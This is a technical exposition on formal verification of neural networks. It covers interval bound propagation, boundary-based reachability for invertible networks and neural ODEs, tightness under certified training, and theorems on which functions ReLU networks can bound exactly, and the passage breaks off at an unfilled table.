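Some networks are invertible by design. In a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), a network g sets the velocity dx/dt = g(x) of a moving point. The input is the starting position, and the output is the position at a fixed later time. Solving the equation backwards in time from the output recovers the input.

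For other networks, Liang and colleagues bound the determinant of the Jacobian with interval arithmetic and check that the bounds exclude 0. The test requires a differentiable network, so it doesn't apply to ReLU networks. A non-zero determinant guarantees only that the network is invertible near each input, so inputs further apart may share an output. The extremes still lie on the boundary of the input box, because an output's partial derivatives would all be 0 at an interior extreme. That would make a row of the Jacobian 0, and therefore the determinant 0.

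Their assumption about the safe set is too weak in three or more dimensions. They require the set to be simply connected, meaning that every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. A thick spherical shell meets this requirement and can contain the whole surface of a cube but not its centre. A network that returns its input unchanged would pass the check on the cube's surface and still be unsafe at the centre. Safe sets that are boxes don't have this problem.

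In the paper's first example, a network with two inputs and five hidden units, interval arithmetic needed 10,000 pieces of the input box to prove safety, but only 400 pieces of its boundary. With n inputs, dividing each side of the box into k parts gives kⁿ pieces of the box and 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ pieces of the boundary, so the boundary has fewer pieces only when k is greater than 2n.

The timings on a two-dimensional neural ODE by Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, fit this count. They used zonotopes and stopped at the first division that proved safety:

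| Parts per side | Whole box: pieces | Whole box: seconds | Boundary: pieces | Boundary: seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 4 | 29.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 32.0 | 8 | 106.1 |
| 3 | 9 | 111.7 | 12 | 159.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 235.0 | 16 | 220.8 (safe) |
| 7 | 49 | 671.3 (safe) | | |

With each side cut into four parts, the whole box and its boundary had the same number of pieces and took about the same time to process, but only the boundary gave bounds tight enough for a proof. On a 12-dimensional neural ODE, the proof failed with the whole box unsplit but succeeded with its 24 faces in about 7,400 seconds. Halving every side of the box would have produced 4,096 pieces.

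When a network is not invertible on the whole box, Liang and colleagues discard interior pieces where they can prove it is invertible. In one example, this left 9,071 of 40,000 pieces to propagate. In another experiment, the proof took 35.6 seconds, including 10.4 seconds to test for invertibility, compared with 47.3 seconds using the whole box.

Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Mixed Monotonicity Reachability Analysis of Neural ODE*, combined the boundary with decomposition functions for differential equations. On a two-dimensional spiral, using only the boundary improved their tightness score from 24.59 to 12.05, where lower is tighter, but increased the time from 0.66 to 2.84 seconds. On a five-dimensional system, the score didn't change and the time rose from 0.83 to 7.06 seconds. The times grew by factors close to the number of faces, 4 and 10, as we would expect without splitting.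 Using zonotopes on the boundary gave a score of 1.15 on the spiral but took 70.8 seconds. Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, outlines a verifier that also splits the input set.

Covering the boundary of the image can also give a box that is minimal up to a chosen error. *End Cover for Initial Value Problem* (Zhang and Yap, 2026), a working draft on differential equations in general, covers this boundary with small boxes that stay within ε of it in every coordinate. Because all coordinate extremes lie on the boundary, the smallest box around the cover exceeds the minimal box by at most ε on each side. On a predator–prey model, covering the boundary with ε = 0.01 was much faster than covering the whole image with ε = 0.1. Searching for the extremes can still be hard for invertible systems. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves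 an NP-completeness result for neural ODEs with only five dimensions.

### Networks that change the dimension

The invertibility argument does not apply to a classifier that maps 784 pixels to 10 scores, because no continuous map from a box into a space of lower dimension is one-to-one. For such a map, the image of a ball around an interior input need not contain a ball around that input's output. For example, f has two inputs and one output, and 1 is an endpoint of the image of every ball around (0, 0).

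Adding outputs doesn't solve the problem. The map from x to the pair (x, 1 − |x|) is one-to-one and has a continuous inverse on its image, but on [−1, 1] its second output is largest at the interior point 0. The image is a bent line in the plane, which contains no ball.

Some networks that reduce the dimension do reach all their extremes on the boundary. For a differentiable output, it is enough that its partial derivatives are never all 0 at the same interior input. Liang and colleagues use another condition, that the network is an open map, which means that it sends open sets to open sets. Interior inputs then can't attain extremes, even if several inputs share an output. They prove that a network is an open map if

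- no layer is wider than the one before it,
- every weight matrix has full rank, and
- every activation is continuous and strictly monotonic.

Under the first two conditions, each affine layer maps onto the next space, so it is an open map. The third condition excludes ReLU, which maps every negative number to zero. A layer that is wider than the one before it can also create an extreme output in the interior of the input box. For example, the network tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) has one input and two hidden units, and reaches its maximum at x = 0.

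If only the later layers meet the conditions, the method can start at those layers. For a sigmoid network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 units, Liang and colleagues applied IBP to the first hidden layer and then propagated the eight faces of the resulting four-dimensional box. The two output intervals were 5% and 10% narrower than with IBP alone.

The experiments also covered networks with random weights that met all the conditions. On two small ones, with four and five inputs, propagating the faces with IBP narrowed the output intervals by 6% to 11% on average, depending on the network and the size of the input box. With DeepZ, a zonotope-based verifier, the average reduction ranged from 2% to 23% on networks with up to 80 inputs. The paper's text gives 25% to 40% for DeepZ, but its tables do not support those figures.

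## How far deep networks fall short of the minimal box

In the examples worked by hand so far, a loose IBP interval was typically two or three times as wide as the minimal one. In a deep network it can be thousands of times as wide, because each layer starts from a box that is already too large.

To follow the loss step by step, take a linear layer that sends (x1, x2) to

((x1 + x2)/√2, (x1 − x2)/√2).

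This layer is a reflection, so it preserves lengths, and applying it twice returns the original point. The first layer maps the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1] to a tilted square with corners (√2, 0), (0, √2), (−√2, 0) and (0, −√2). IBP returns the box [−√2, √2] × [−√2, √2], which is minimal, but half of its area is unreachable. When one coordinate is close to √2, the other must be close to 0, and a box can't represent this relation.

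A second copy of the layer maps the tilted square back to the original one, which has radius 1. But IBP propagates the whole box, including the unreachable corner (√2, √2), which the layer sends to (2, 0), so the IBP radius is 2. Each further copy multiplies the IBP radius by √2. After ten layers, the image is again the original square, but the IBP box is 32 times as wide.

*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) shows that interval bounds can grow exponentially even for linear models because of the wrapping effect, the error added by enclosing each layer's output in a box. To reduce this effect, the paper replaces intervals with affine arithmetic, which writes each unit as a linear expression in shared variables. Terms of opposite sign can then cancel, so the bounds are sharp for linear transformations.

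### The two radii of a deep linear network

The formulas for two linear layers extend to a deep linear network with weight matrices W_1, …, W_L. If the input box has radius vector ε, the IBP radius is |W_1|ε after the first layer, |W_2||W_1|ε after the second, and so on. At the output, we have

minimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W_1| ε, IBP radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W_1| ε.

The propagation tightness of an output is the first radius divided by the second. Positive and negative paths can cancel only in the first radius, so this ratio measures the fraction of the total path weight that remains after cancellation. It is 1/32 for the ten reflections. Multiplying ε by a constant multiplies both radii by that constant, so the ratio does not depend on the size of the box.

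### Random weights

Before training, the weights are random and many paths cancel. In a network with one input, one output and d hidden units, where each weight is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the IBP radius is always d times the input radius. The minimal radius is the input radius times the absolute value of a sum of d random signs.

For d = 2, the sum is 2 or −2 with probability 1/4 each, and 0 with probability 1/2. Its average absolute value is 1, so the tightness is 1/2 on average. For d = 4, the absolute value is 4 in two of the 16 sign patterns, 2 in eight and 0 in six. The average is 24/16 = 1.5, so the average tightness falls to 1.5/4 = 0.375. In general, the sum is a random walk, which typically ends about √d from zero after d steps, so the tightness is of order √d/d = 1/√d.

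Mao and colleagues derive the exact ratio of expected radii for two linear layers with independent Gaussian weights of mean 0. Suppose for simplicity that both variances are 1. The product of two independent weights has an average absolute value of 2/π, so the d paths between an input and an output contribute 2d/π to the IBP radius. To find their contribution to the minimal radius, fix the first layer's weights. The sum of the path products is then Gaussian, and its standard deviation is the length of the vector of those d weights. Its average absolute value is √(2/π) times that length. Averaging over the first layer as well and dividing by 2d/π gives

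τ(d) = √π · Γ((d + 1)/2) / (d · Γ(d/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large d, this is close to √(π/(2d)).

| Hidden width d | τ(d) |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.785 |
| 10 | 0.387 |
| 100 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.056 |

The last value is for the penultimate layer of CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network and the usual test case for certified training (training a network so that a verifier can prove its robustness).

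Tightness decreases exponentially with depth. For a network with L layers whose narrowest hidden layer has width d, Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio of expected radii is at most τ(d) raised to the power L/2, rounded down. The proof groups the layers into pairs, each of which multiplies the ratio by at most τ(d). By the triangle inequality, cancellation between pairs can only reduce the minimal radius further. With ten layers of width 500, the bound is 0.056⁵, less than one in a million.

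ReLU improves tightness only slightly. At a given input, each hidden unit of a randomly initialized network is active with probability 1/2, so about half the paths remain. With half as many paths to cancel, a wide two-layer ReLU network is about √2 times as tight as the linear one. Simulations gave factors of 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one. In a revised version of their paper, Mao and colleagues report machine-checked Lean proofs of all their theoretical results.

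*Expected Tight Bounds for Robust Training* (2019) computes bounds for networks with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 units and random weights. For input intervals of radius 0.05, the layer-by-layer bounds on one network's first output were −10.1 and 19.1. The paper lists the layer-by-layer bounds in a table because they were too loose to plot with its other bounds and the sampled outputs.

### Why rescaling the weights does not help

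One response to exploding intervals is to start with smaller weights, as Shi and colleagues do in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021). They define a layer's "difference gain" as the average interval width after the layer divided by the average width before it, and they call bounds stable if this gain is close to 1. Common initializations give a much larger gain, so they choose one that keeps the width roughly constant from layer to layer.

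This makes training easier but leaves the tightness unchanged, because rescaling a layer's weights multiplies both radii by the same constant. For the same reason, τ(d) does not depend on the variance of the weights.

Suppose every layer of a linear network has 500 units and weights of variance 1/500, which keeps ordinary signals at a constant size. The minimal radius then stays roughly constant after the first layer, while the IBP radius grows about 18-fold per layer. If we divide all the weights by 18, the IBP radius stays constant but the minimal radius shrinks 18-fold per layer, so the ratio between them still grows about 18-fold per layer.

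In practice, Mao and colleagues found that the tightness of their networks still fell exponentially with depth when they used the initialization of Shi and colleagues, even though the loss computed from the IBP bounds improved slightly.

### Local tightness in ReLU networks

The minimal box of a large ReLU network is hard to compute, and so is the exact tightness of its interval bounds. Mao and colleagues therefore measure tightness on an infinitesimally small box around an input. If no pre-activation is exactly 0 at that input, the network behaves on this box like a linear network made up of its active paths.

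Let D_k be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active unit of layer k and a 0 for each inactive one, and let **1** be a vector of ones. If the box has the same radius in every direction, the local tightness of each output is its entry in the first of these vectors divided by its entry in the second:

|W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) ⋯ D_1 W_1| **1**, |W_L| D_(L−1) |W_(L−1)| ⋯ D_1 |W_1| **1**.

At the input (0.75, 0), both hidden units of the small network are active. The two paths from x1 to y1 cancel and the two from x2 add up, so the minimal radius of y1 is |0| + |2| = 2 times the input radius. The IBP radius is 4 times the input radius, which gives a local tightness of 1/2. At (0.25, 0.75), only h1 is active, so no paths cancel and the local tightness is 1.

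Shrinking the box around (0.75, 0) doesn't bring the ratio closer to 1. At radius 0.1, the minimal interval for y1 has width 0.4 and the IBP interval has width 0.8. At radius 0.001, the widths are 0.004 and 0.008. The excess width goes to 0, which is why splitting a box helps verification, but the IBP interval stays twice as wide as the minimal one. Shrinking can even lower the tightness, since IBP is exact for y1 on the full square.

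For larger boxes, some units switch between active and inactive, and local tightness is only an approximation. Mao and colleagues checked this approximation with mixed-integer linear programming, which represents the state of each undecided ReLU by a binary variable and can find the exact minimum and maximum of each output. They tested three-layer convolutional networks, some trained adversarially and others with IBP.

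For networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a radius of 0.05, the average relative error was at most 0.5% up to that radius and reached 2.2% at twice the radius. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the error stayed below 0.3% for the adversarially trained network, while local tightness was about 1.2% too high for the IBP-trained one. The CIFAR-10 check offers less support than the paper suggests for the measurements below at radius 8/255. The paper says the check covers large perturbations because it includes a radius of 0.01, which it says exceeds 8/255, but 8/255 is about 0.031.

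### What training does to tightness

Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the worst input it finds. IBP training computes the loss from IBP's bounds on the score differences, which gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Of the two, only IBP training penalizes a network for having a large IBP box. Training can reduce this penalty without changing the function the network computes, by removing paths that cancel each other.

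Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for deep linear networks. Under their conditions, a small gradient step that lowers the extra loss from propagating a box instead of a single point never lowers the tightness. The conditions are restrictive. For example, the tightness must be the same for every input-output pair, and the minimal radii must be less sensitive, in relative terms, to the weights than the IBP radii are.

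Their 2023 experiments tested whether ReLU networks behave the same way. They compared five training methods on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer convolutional network, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255 or 8/255 of its range. SABR runs IBP only on a small box around an adversarial input. IBP-R adds IBP bounds to adversarial training as a weak regularizer, and COLT does not use IBP bounds. Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the answer.

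| Training method | Radius | Tightness | Standard accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2 | not reported |
| COLT | 2/255 | 0.009 | 78.4 | 60.7 |
| IBP-R | 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2 | 62.0 |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6 | 57.7 |
| IBP | 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3 | not reported |
| COLT | 8/255 | 0.057 | 51.7 | 26.7 |
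| IBP-R | 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4 | 27.9 |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2 | 31.2 |
| IBP | 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2 | 31.0 |

At 2/255, the IBP intervals of the adversarially trained network were about 1,000 times as wide as the minimal ones, while those of the IBP-trained network were only about 1.25 times as wide. (The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers, so small differences from the other rows mean little.)

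In another experiment, Mao and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.00001 to 0.05 on a three-layer network. Tightness rose with the radius under IBP training, reaching 0.98, but barely changed under adversarial training.

### The trade-off with accuracy

At both radii, the methods with higher tightness had lower standard accuracy. A network with tightness close to 1 has almost no cancelling paths, and it can represent few functions under the sign conditions for propagation invariance. Certified accuracy at 2/255 was highest for IBP-R, whose IBP intervals were about 30 times as wide as the minimal ones, but at 8/255 it was highest for the two methods with tightness above 0.9.

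IBP-R can do well with such loose intervals because Mao and colleagues measured certified accuracy with MN-BaB, a complete verifier that combines tighter bounds with case splitting and can prove robustness where IBP fails. Tightness also depends on how we write a network, whereas robustness depends only on the function it computes. The ten reflections compute the identity function, so they are as robust as a single layer with the identity matrix, but their tightness is 1/32 instead of 1.

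SABR can vary tightness gradually. Its small box has a radius of λ times the full radius, so λ = 1 gives IBP training and λ = 0 gives adversarial training. On CNN7 at 2/255, lowering λ from 1 improved both standard and certified accuracy until λ reached about 0.4, where the tightness fell below 0.5. The tightness of a SABR-trained network depended mainly on the radius of the small box used in training, and much less on the radius of the full box. Mao and colleagues conclude that high tightness is not generally necessary for robustness, and that training methods should reduce it as far as certification allows.

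Adversarially trained networks are too hard for current verifiers to certify on most images. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, tested adversarially trained CNN7 networks on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the network withstood a strong suite of attacks on 73.3% of the test images, but the verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500. At 8/255, it certified none. The networks may be robust on many of the uncertified images, but the verifier couldn't prove it within 600 seconds per image.

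### Width and depth after training

At random initialization, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, so IBP training has less looseness to remove from a wide network than from a deep one. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers. Tightness fell up to that depth and then rose, which suggests that keeping the boxes small reduced the flexibility of the deeper networks more.

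Widening the networks produced no such turning point. On MNIST with a radius of 0.1, Mao and colleagues widened a fully connected network with six hidden layers from 100 to 400 units per layer. Its certified accuracy rose from 67.7% to 79.9% while its tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

Narrow layers can enlarge even the minimal box. If the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a space with many more dimensions, a linear network can compress each data point to k numbers and reconstruct it perfectly. But a box around the point extends outside the subspace, and for a random subspace the reconstruction enlarges the box. With k = 100, the minimal radius grows about 8-fold and the IBP radius about 64-fold. If the hidden layer is as wide as the input, the network can use the identity matrix and leave the box unchanged.

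*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) retested the advantage of width on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. It searched for the best available trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy instead of comparing single networks. The wide CNN7 did very well, but with SABR the standard CNN7 supplied more than half of the best trade-offs, mostly those with high certified accuracy. The verifier had only 300 seconds per image, which may have favoured smaller networks.

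### Later results

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) tuned a larger set of training methods more carefully and measured tightness again. At the small radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the large radii, tightness was much higher overall and had no clear relation to certified accuracy. Networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy, and the one with the highest certified accuracy did not always have the lowest tightness. These results support the 2023 finding for small perturbations.

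Accuracies reported in 2026 show the same split. The first three rows below come from Kaulen and colleagues, who used CNN7 on CIFAR-10. MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the adversarial loss and the IBP loss. The last row gives results for a method by De Palma that also combines adversarial outputs with IBP bounds, but trains the network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one.

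| Training method | Standard, 2/255 (%) | Certified, 2/255 (%) | Standard, 8/255 (%) | Certified, 8/255 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP | 69.2 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| CC-Dist | 81.6 | 64.4 | 55.2 | 35.1 |

At radius 2/255, the three methods that rely less on IBP bounds gain more than 8 percentage points of certified accuracy and more than 10 points of standard accuracy over plain IBP training. At radius 8/255, their certified accuracy is no higher than that of plain IBP training, and they gain only 3 to 4 points of standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large radii has stalled since the first IBP-trained networks.

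Their figures are somewhat optimistic because they tuned on the test set, as is common. When they tuned on separate validation images, the trade-offs at 2/255 were worse for every method. Even with test-set tuning, the best networks at 8/255 misclassify almost half of the unmodified images. De Palma's adversarially trained network misclassifies about 22%, but the verifier could not certify it on any image.

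## Functions for which no network makes interval propagation exact

Choosing another network for the same function can sometimes make interval bounds exact, as when the identity matrix replaces the ten reflections. But for some functions, every ReLU network that computes them gives loose bounds on some box.

On a single box, we can always make IBP exact if we already know the true range. Write

clip(t) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(t))

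for the earlier one-path network that cuts off values below 0 and above 1. On [−1, 1], clipping the output of ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) leaves the function |x| unchanged but shrinks the IBP bounds from [0, 2] to [0, 1], the true range. But on [−0.5, 0.5], IBP gives [0, 1] with or without the clip, while the true range is [0, 0.5]. Clipping at 0.5 instead would change the function on the larger interval. The harder problem is to find one network that is exact on every box.

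### Equal outputs at different inputs

Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network for |x| is exact on every box. Their theorem uses the hull (smallest enclosing box) of a set of inputs. A box lies in the relative interior of the hull if it stays strictly between the hull's bounds in every coordinate where the hull has positive width. The theorem is:

Suppose a ReLU network has the same output y at every point of a closed, bounded, non-empty set N. Then the relative interior of the hull of N contains a box M whose IBP output contains y.

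For |x|, take y = 1 and N = {−1, 1}. For any network, there is an interval [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 on which IBP's output contains 1. Since |x| is below 1 on [a, b], IBP is not minimal there. The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks as well as fully connected ones.

The proof builds the network from elementary operations and uses induction on their number. For a single operation, M can be one point, the centre of the hull:

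- Copying a number, or multiplying it by a non-zero constant, never gives the same output for two different inputs. N is therefore a single point, and M is that point.
- ReLU also has only one input for each positive output. If y = 0, N contains no positive numbers, so the centre of its hull is not positive either and ReLU sends it to 0.
- For addition, N lies on the line x1 + x2 = y. If x1 ranges over [p, q] on N, then x2 ranges over [y − q, y − p], and the midpoints of these intervals add up to y.

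A constant has the same output everywhere, so the centre works for it too. For two networks side by side, we find a box for each and take the product of the two boxes.

The remaining case is a network h followed by a network g. Since g outputs y at every point of h(N), by the induction hypothesis there is a box M′ in the relative interior of the hull of h(N) for which IBP on g gives an output containing y. By a separate lemma, also proved by induction, there is a box M in the relative interior of the hull of N for which IBP on h gives an output containing M′. IBP is monotonic, so its output for the whole network on M contains y.

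Copying a number makes IBP loose because IBP does not track that the copies are equal. M′ may require one copy to lie in one interval and the other copy to lie in a different interval. If the intervals are disjoint, no single input meets both requirements, but under IBP it is enough for M to cover both intervals.

To apply this to |x|, let h(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)), and let g add the two coordinates. The inputs 1 and −1 give the hidden points (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose hull is a unit square with centre (0.5, 0.5). The first coordinate is 0.5 only at x = 0.5, and the second only at x = −0.5. The smallest interval containing both inputs is M = [−0.5, 0.5], the interval on which the clip failed.

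The theorem depends on the activation, because a network with |t| as its activation computes |x| with one unit, and IBP is exact for that network. Mirman and colleagues note that their results extend to bounded monotone activations but not non-monotone ones. In their preliminary experiments, non-monotone activations made networks no easier to train or certify.

### Three points on a line

Mirman and colleagues apply the theorem to the points −2, 0 and 2 with labels −1, 1 and −1, where the sign of the output is the predicted label. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a network could be robust around each point at every radius below 1, as the network 1 − |x| is.

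No ReLU network lets IBP prove robustness at every radius below 1. Such a network would be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would output 0 at both −1 and 1. By the theorem, IBP's output would contain 0 on some interval strictly inside [−1, 1]. That interval lies in [−ε, ε] for some ε below 1, so IBP could not prove robustness at radius ε.

Still, some networks come close. If we write 1 − |x| as 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), IBP's lower bound on [−ε, ε] is 1 − 2ε, which proves robustness only for radii below 0.5. Now consider

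f(x) = clip(50(x + 1.01)) − clip(50(x − 0.99)) − 0.5.

On [−0.99, 0.99], the first clip is always 1 and the second always 0, so IBP returns exactly 0.5. On the intervals of the same radius around −2 and 2, it returns exactly −0.5. At radius 0.995, IBP's lower bound around 0 is 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.5 = 0, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.25. Steeper clips move this radius closer to 1.

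Mirman and colleagues present their results as an explanation for why certified networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. This example weakens that explanation, because the theorem does not rule out certification at any fixed radius below 1.

### The limit for one hidden layer

The network above has two hidden layers, and the limit is much stricter with only one. Mirman and colleagues consider the points 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels −1 and 1, and require the output at each point to equal its label. They prove that, for any radius α between 0 and 1, IBP cannot certify ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points at radius α for any network with one hidden layer. Certification is therefore impossible for 9 or more points at α = 0.5, and for 25 or more at α = 0.1.

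The output must change by 2 between neighbouring points, so its slope must reach at least 1 on the way up and −1 on the way down. Each reversal needs hidden units whose kinks change the slope by at least 2 in total. In a network with one hidden layer, every such unit is active from its kink all the way to one end of the line. The active units therefore accumulate towards the ends. Their slopes largely cancel in the true output, but IBP adds up the absolute values. With ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points, this sum exceeds 2/α at the first or last point. A unit that is active at the centre of a box of radius α contributes at least α/2 times its absolute slope to IBP's radius, so that radius exceeds 1, while the output at the point is only 1 or −1. (The full proof also deals with outputs that move further from 0 on either side of the point.)

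A second hidden layer removes this limit for every α below 1. We can add one steep clip at each odd number between neighbouring points, alternating between rises and falls. Every clip is constant on the boxes around the points, so IBP is exact there however many points there are.

### With one input, only monotone functions are exact

The theorem also shows for which functions of one input interval propagation can be exact on every box. Suppose a ReLU network f with one input and one output is not monotone. Then there are inputs p < q < r such that f(q) is either higher than both f(p) and f(r) or lower than both. In the first case, choose a value y below f(q) but above f(p) and f(r). By continuity, f equals y somewhere between p and q and somewhere between q and r. Let s be the last such input before q and t the first after it.

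Between s and t, the output is above y. But by the theorem with N = {s, t}, IBP's output contains y on some interval [a, b] with s < a ≤ b < t, so IBP's lower bound on [a, b] is too low. The second case works the same way with the upper bound.

So if IBP is minimal on every box, the function is monotone. The converse also holds for piecewise linear functions on an interval, and can be proved with the sums of steps that Baader and colleagues use.

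### The maximum of two inputs

Monotonicity does not guarantee that a function of several inputs has a propagation invariant network. The function max(x1, x2) never falls as either input rises, so its values at two corners of any box give its range there, but no ReLU network that computes it is propagation invariant. The maximum equals 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the smallest box containing both points is the unit square, but the function is below 1 everywhere inside that square. By the theorem, IBP's output contains 1 for some box in the interior, even though the function's true upper bound on that box is below 1.

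For ReLU networks with non-negative weights, which are exact on every box, there is a direct proof that they cannot compute the maximum. Every unit h in such a network satisfies

h(1, 1) + h(0, 0) ≥ h(1, 0) + h(0, 1).

The inputs x1 and x2 satisfy this with equality. Adding units with non-negative weights preserves the inequality, and a bias adds the same amount to both sides.

To see that ReLU preserves it too, let p = h(1, 0), q = h(0, 1) and m = h(0, 0) before ReLU. Because h never falls as an input rises, p and q are at least m. The slope of ReLU never decreases, so moving up by p − m from q raises it at least as much as moving up by the same amount from m:

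ReLU(q + p − m) − ReLU(q) ≥ ReLU(p) − ReLU(m).

The original inequality gives h(1, 1) ≥ q + p − m. Since ReLU(h(1, 1)) ≥ h(1, 1), it is also at least q + p − m, and rearranging gives the inequality for the unit after ReLU. The maximum violates this inequality, because the left side is 1 + 0 and the right side is 1 + 1. Therefore, no choice of width, depth or biases makes interval propagation exact for the maximum.

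### Getting as close as we like

We can, however, approximate the maximum with a network for which IBP is exact. On the unit square, take

f_n(x1, x2) = (1/n) · Σ clip(clip(n·x1 − k + 1) + clip(n·x2 − k + 1)),

where k runs from 1 to n. The two inner clips test whether each input has passed level k, and the outer clip counts the level once even if both have. All paths are positive, so IBP returns exactly the network's values at the lowest and highest corners of any box.

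The network never falls below the maximum and exceeds it by at most 1/(2n). The excess occurs when both inputs are partway through the same level, which makes the outer clip's output too large. With n = 50, IBP's bounds are always within 0.01 of the true range of the maximum. They may miss part of that range because they enclose the outputs of f_n rather than those of the maximum itself.

In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) prove that for every continuous function on a closed, bounded set and any error δ > 0, some ReLU network has IBP bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the set. On boxes of radius 0, this reduces to the classical universal approximation theorem, by which networks can approximate any continuous function.

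*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the result to "squashable" activations, from which we can build a non-decreasing function that levels off at two different heights. For ReLU, one such function is ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0. Multiplying its input by a large number makes it almost a step function. Combinations of these steps approximate the indicator function of a box, which is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, and sums of indicators approximate the target function.

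These theorems don't contradict the impossibility results, which show that the error can't be 0 but don't set a positive lower bound on it. The network depends on δ, and a smaller δ generally needs a larger network. The error is also absolute, so on a box where the target varies by much less than δ, the IBP interval may still be many times as wide as the target's range.

The general construction is far too large for practical use because its size is exponential in the size of the domain. For example, dividing each of m inputs into ten parts gives 10^m cells, or 10^784 for a picture with 784 pixels. Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues also prove that no efficient construction exists, under a standard assumption in complexity theory. If we could efficiently turn any given network into one with nearly exact IBP bounds, a single IBP pass would approximate the original network's range. But they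 show that approximating the range of a network with outputs in [0, 1] is harder than NP-complete problems for any error below 1/2. An error of 1/2 is trivial to achieve, because 1/2 is always within that distance of both bounds.

### Exactness on floating-point numbers

The error can be 0 if we consider only floating-point numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* proves this for any real-valued target function f, continuous or not. The rounded target takes floating-point inputs and returns the value of f rounded to the nearest floating-point number. There is a floating-point network whose IBP lower and upper bounds equal the minimum and maximum of the rounded target on every floating-point box within [−1, 1] in each coordinate.

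IBP can be exact for the rounded target on floating-point inputs without being exact for f on the real numbers. Suppose f is 1 at x = 1/3 and 0 everywhere else. No binary floating-point number equals 1/3, so the rounded target is 0 at every floating-point input. On the box from 0 to 1, IBP on the floating-point network gives [0, 0], but f takes both values 0 and 1. The intervals also enclose the network's outputs as computed with rounding, not its outputs in exact arithmetic.

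The larger of two floating-point numbers is itself a floating-point number, so rounding does not affect the maximum of two inputs. A floating-point network can therefore make IBP exact for max(x1, x2) on all these boxes, which is impossible for ReLU networks on the real numbers. A finite set of inputs helps because the network's errors can all lie between those inputs, as f_n illustrates. At grid points, whose coordinates are multiples of 1/n, every inner clip is 0 or 1, so f_n equals the maximum exactly. In exact arithmetic, IBP on f_n therefore gives the true range of the maximum on every box whose corners are grid points.

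The proof for general targets also adds up levels, using one network for each floating-point value z to indicate whether the target is at least z. On a given box, IBP must return 1 for this network if the target is at least z everywhere in the box, 0 if it is below z everywhere, and [0, 1] otherwise. The lower bounds then add up to the target's minimum and the upper bounds to its maximum.

To build one level's indicator, the proof combines indicators for all the boxes on which the target is always at least z. Indicators for single points would not be enough because, on a box with two points, IBP gives each point's indicator a lower bound of 0 and so cannot show that one of the two is always 1. Including an indicator for the two-point box solves this.

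Even with one input, the construction may need up to about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ intervals for a single level, because there are about 2.1 billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between −1 and 1. The theorem covers correctly rounded versions of common activations, including ReLU, sigmoid and GELU. It even covers the identity function, because rounding errors make the affine layers non-linear.

### What tighter relaxations can express

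Among methods that use linear bounds, such as DeepPoly, the triangle relaxation is the tightest one that treats each ReLU separately. If a ReLU's input t ranges over [l, u] with l < 0 < u, it encloses the ReLU's graph in the triangle given by

ReLU(t) ≥ 0, ReLU(t) ≥ t, ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

On [−1, 1], |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the two terms have linear upper bounds (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. The slopes cancel, so the bounds sum to 1, the exact maximum of |x|.

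Multi-neuron relaxations bound several ReLUs in a layer together. The table shows which functions have a network whose bounds are exact on every box. Most of the entries come from Baader and colleagues, who assume that DeepPoly's lower line for an undecided ReLU has a fixed slope of 0 or 1.

| Method | One input: all monotone functions | One input: all convex functions | One input: all piecewise linear functions | max(x1, x2) |
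| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
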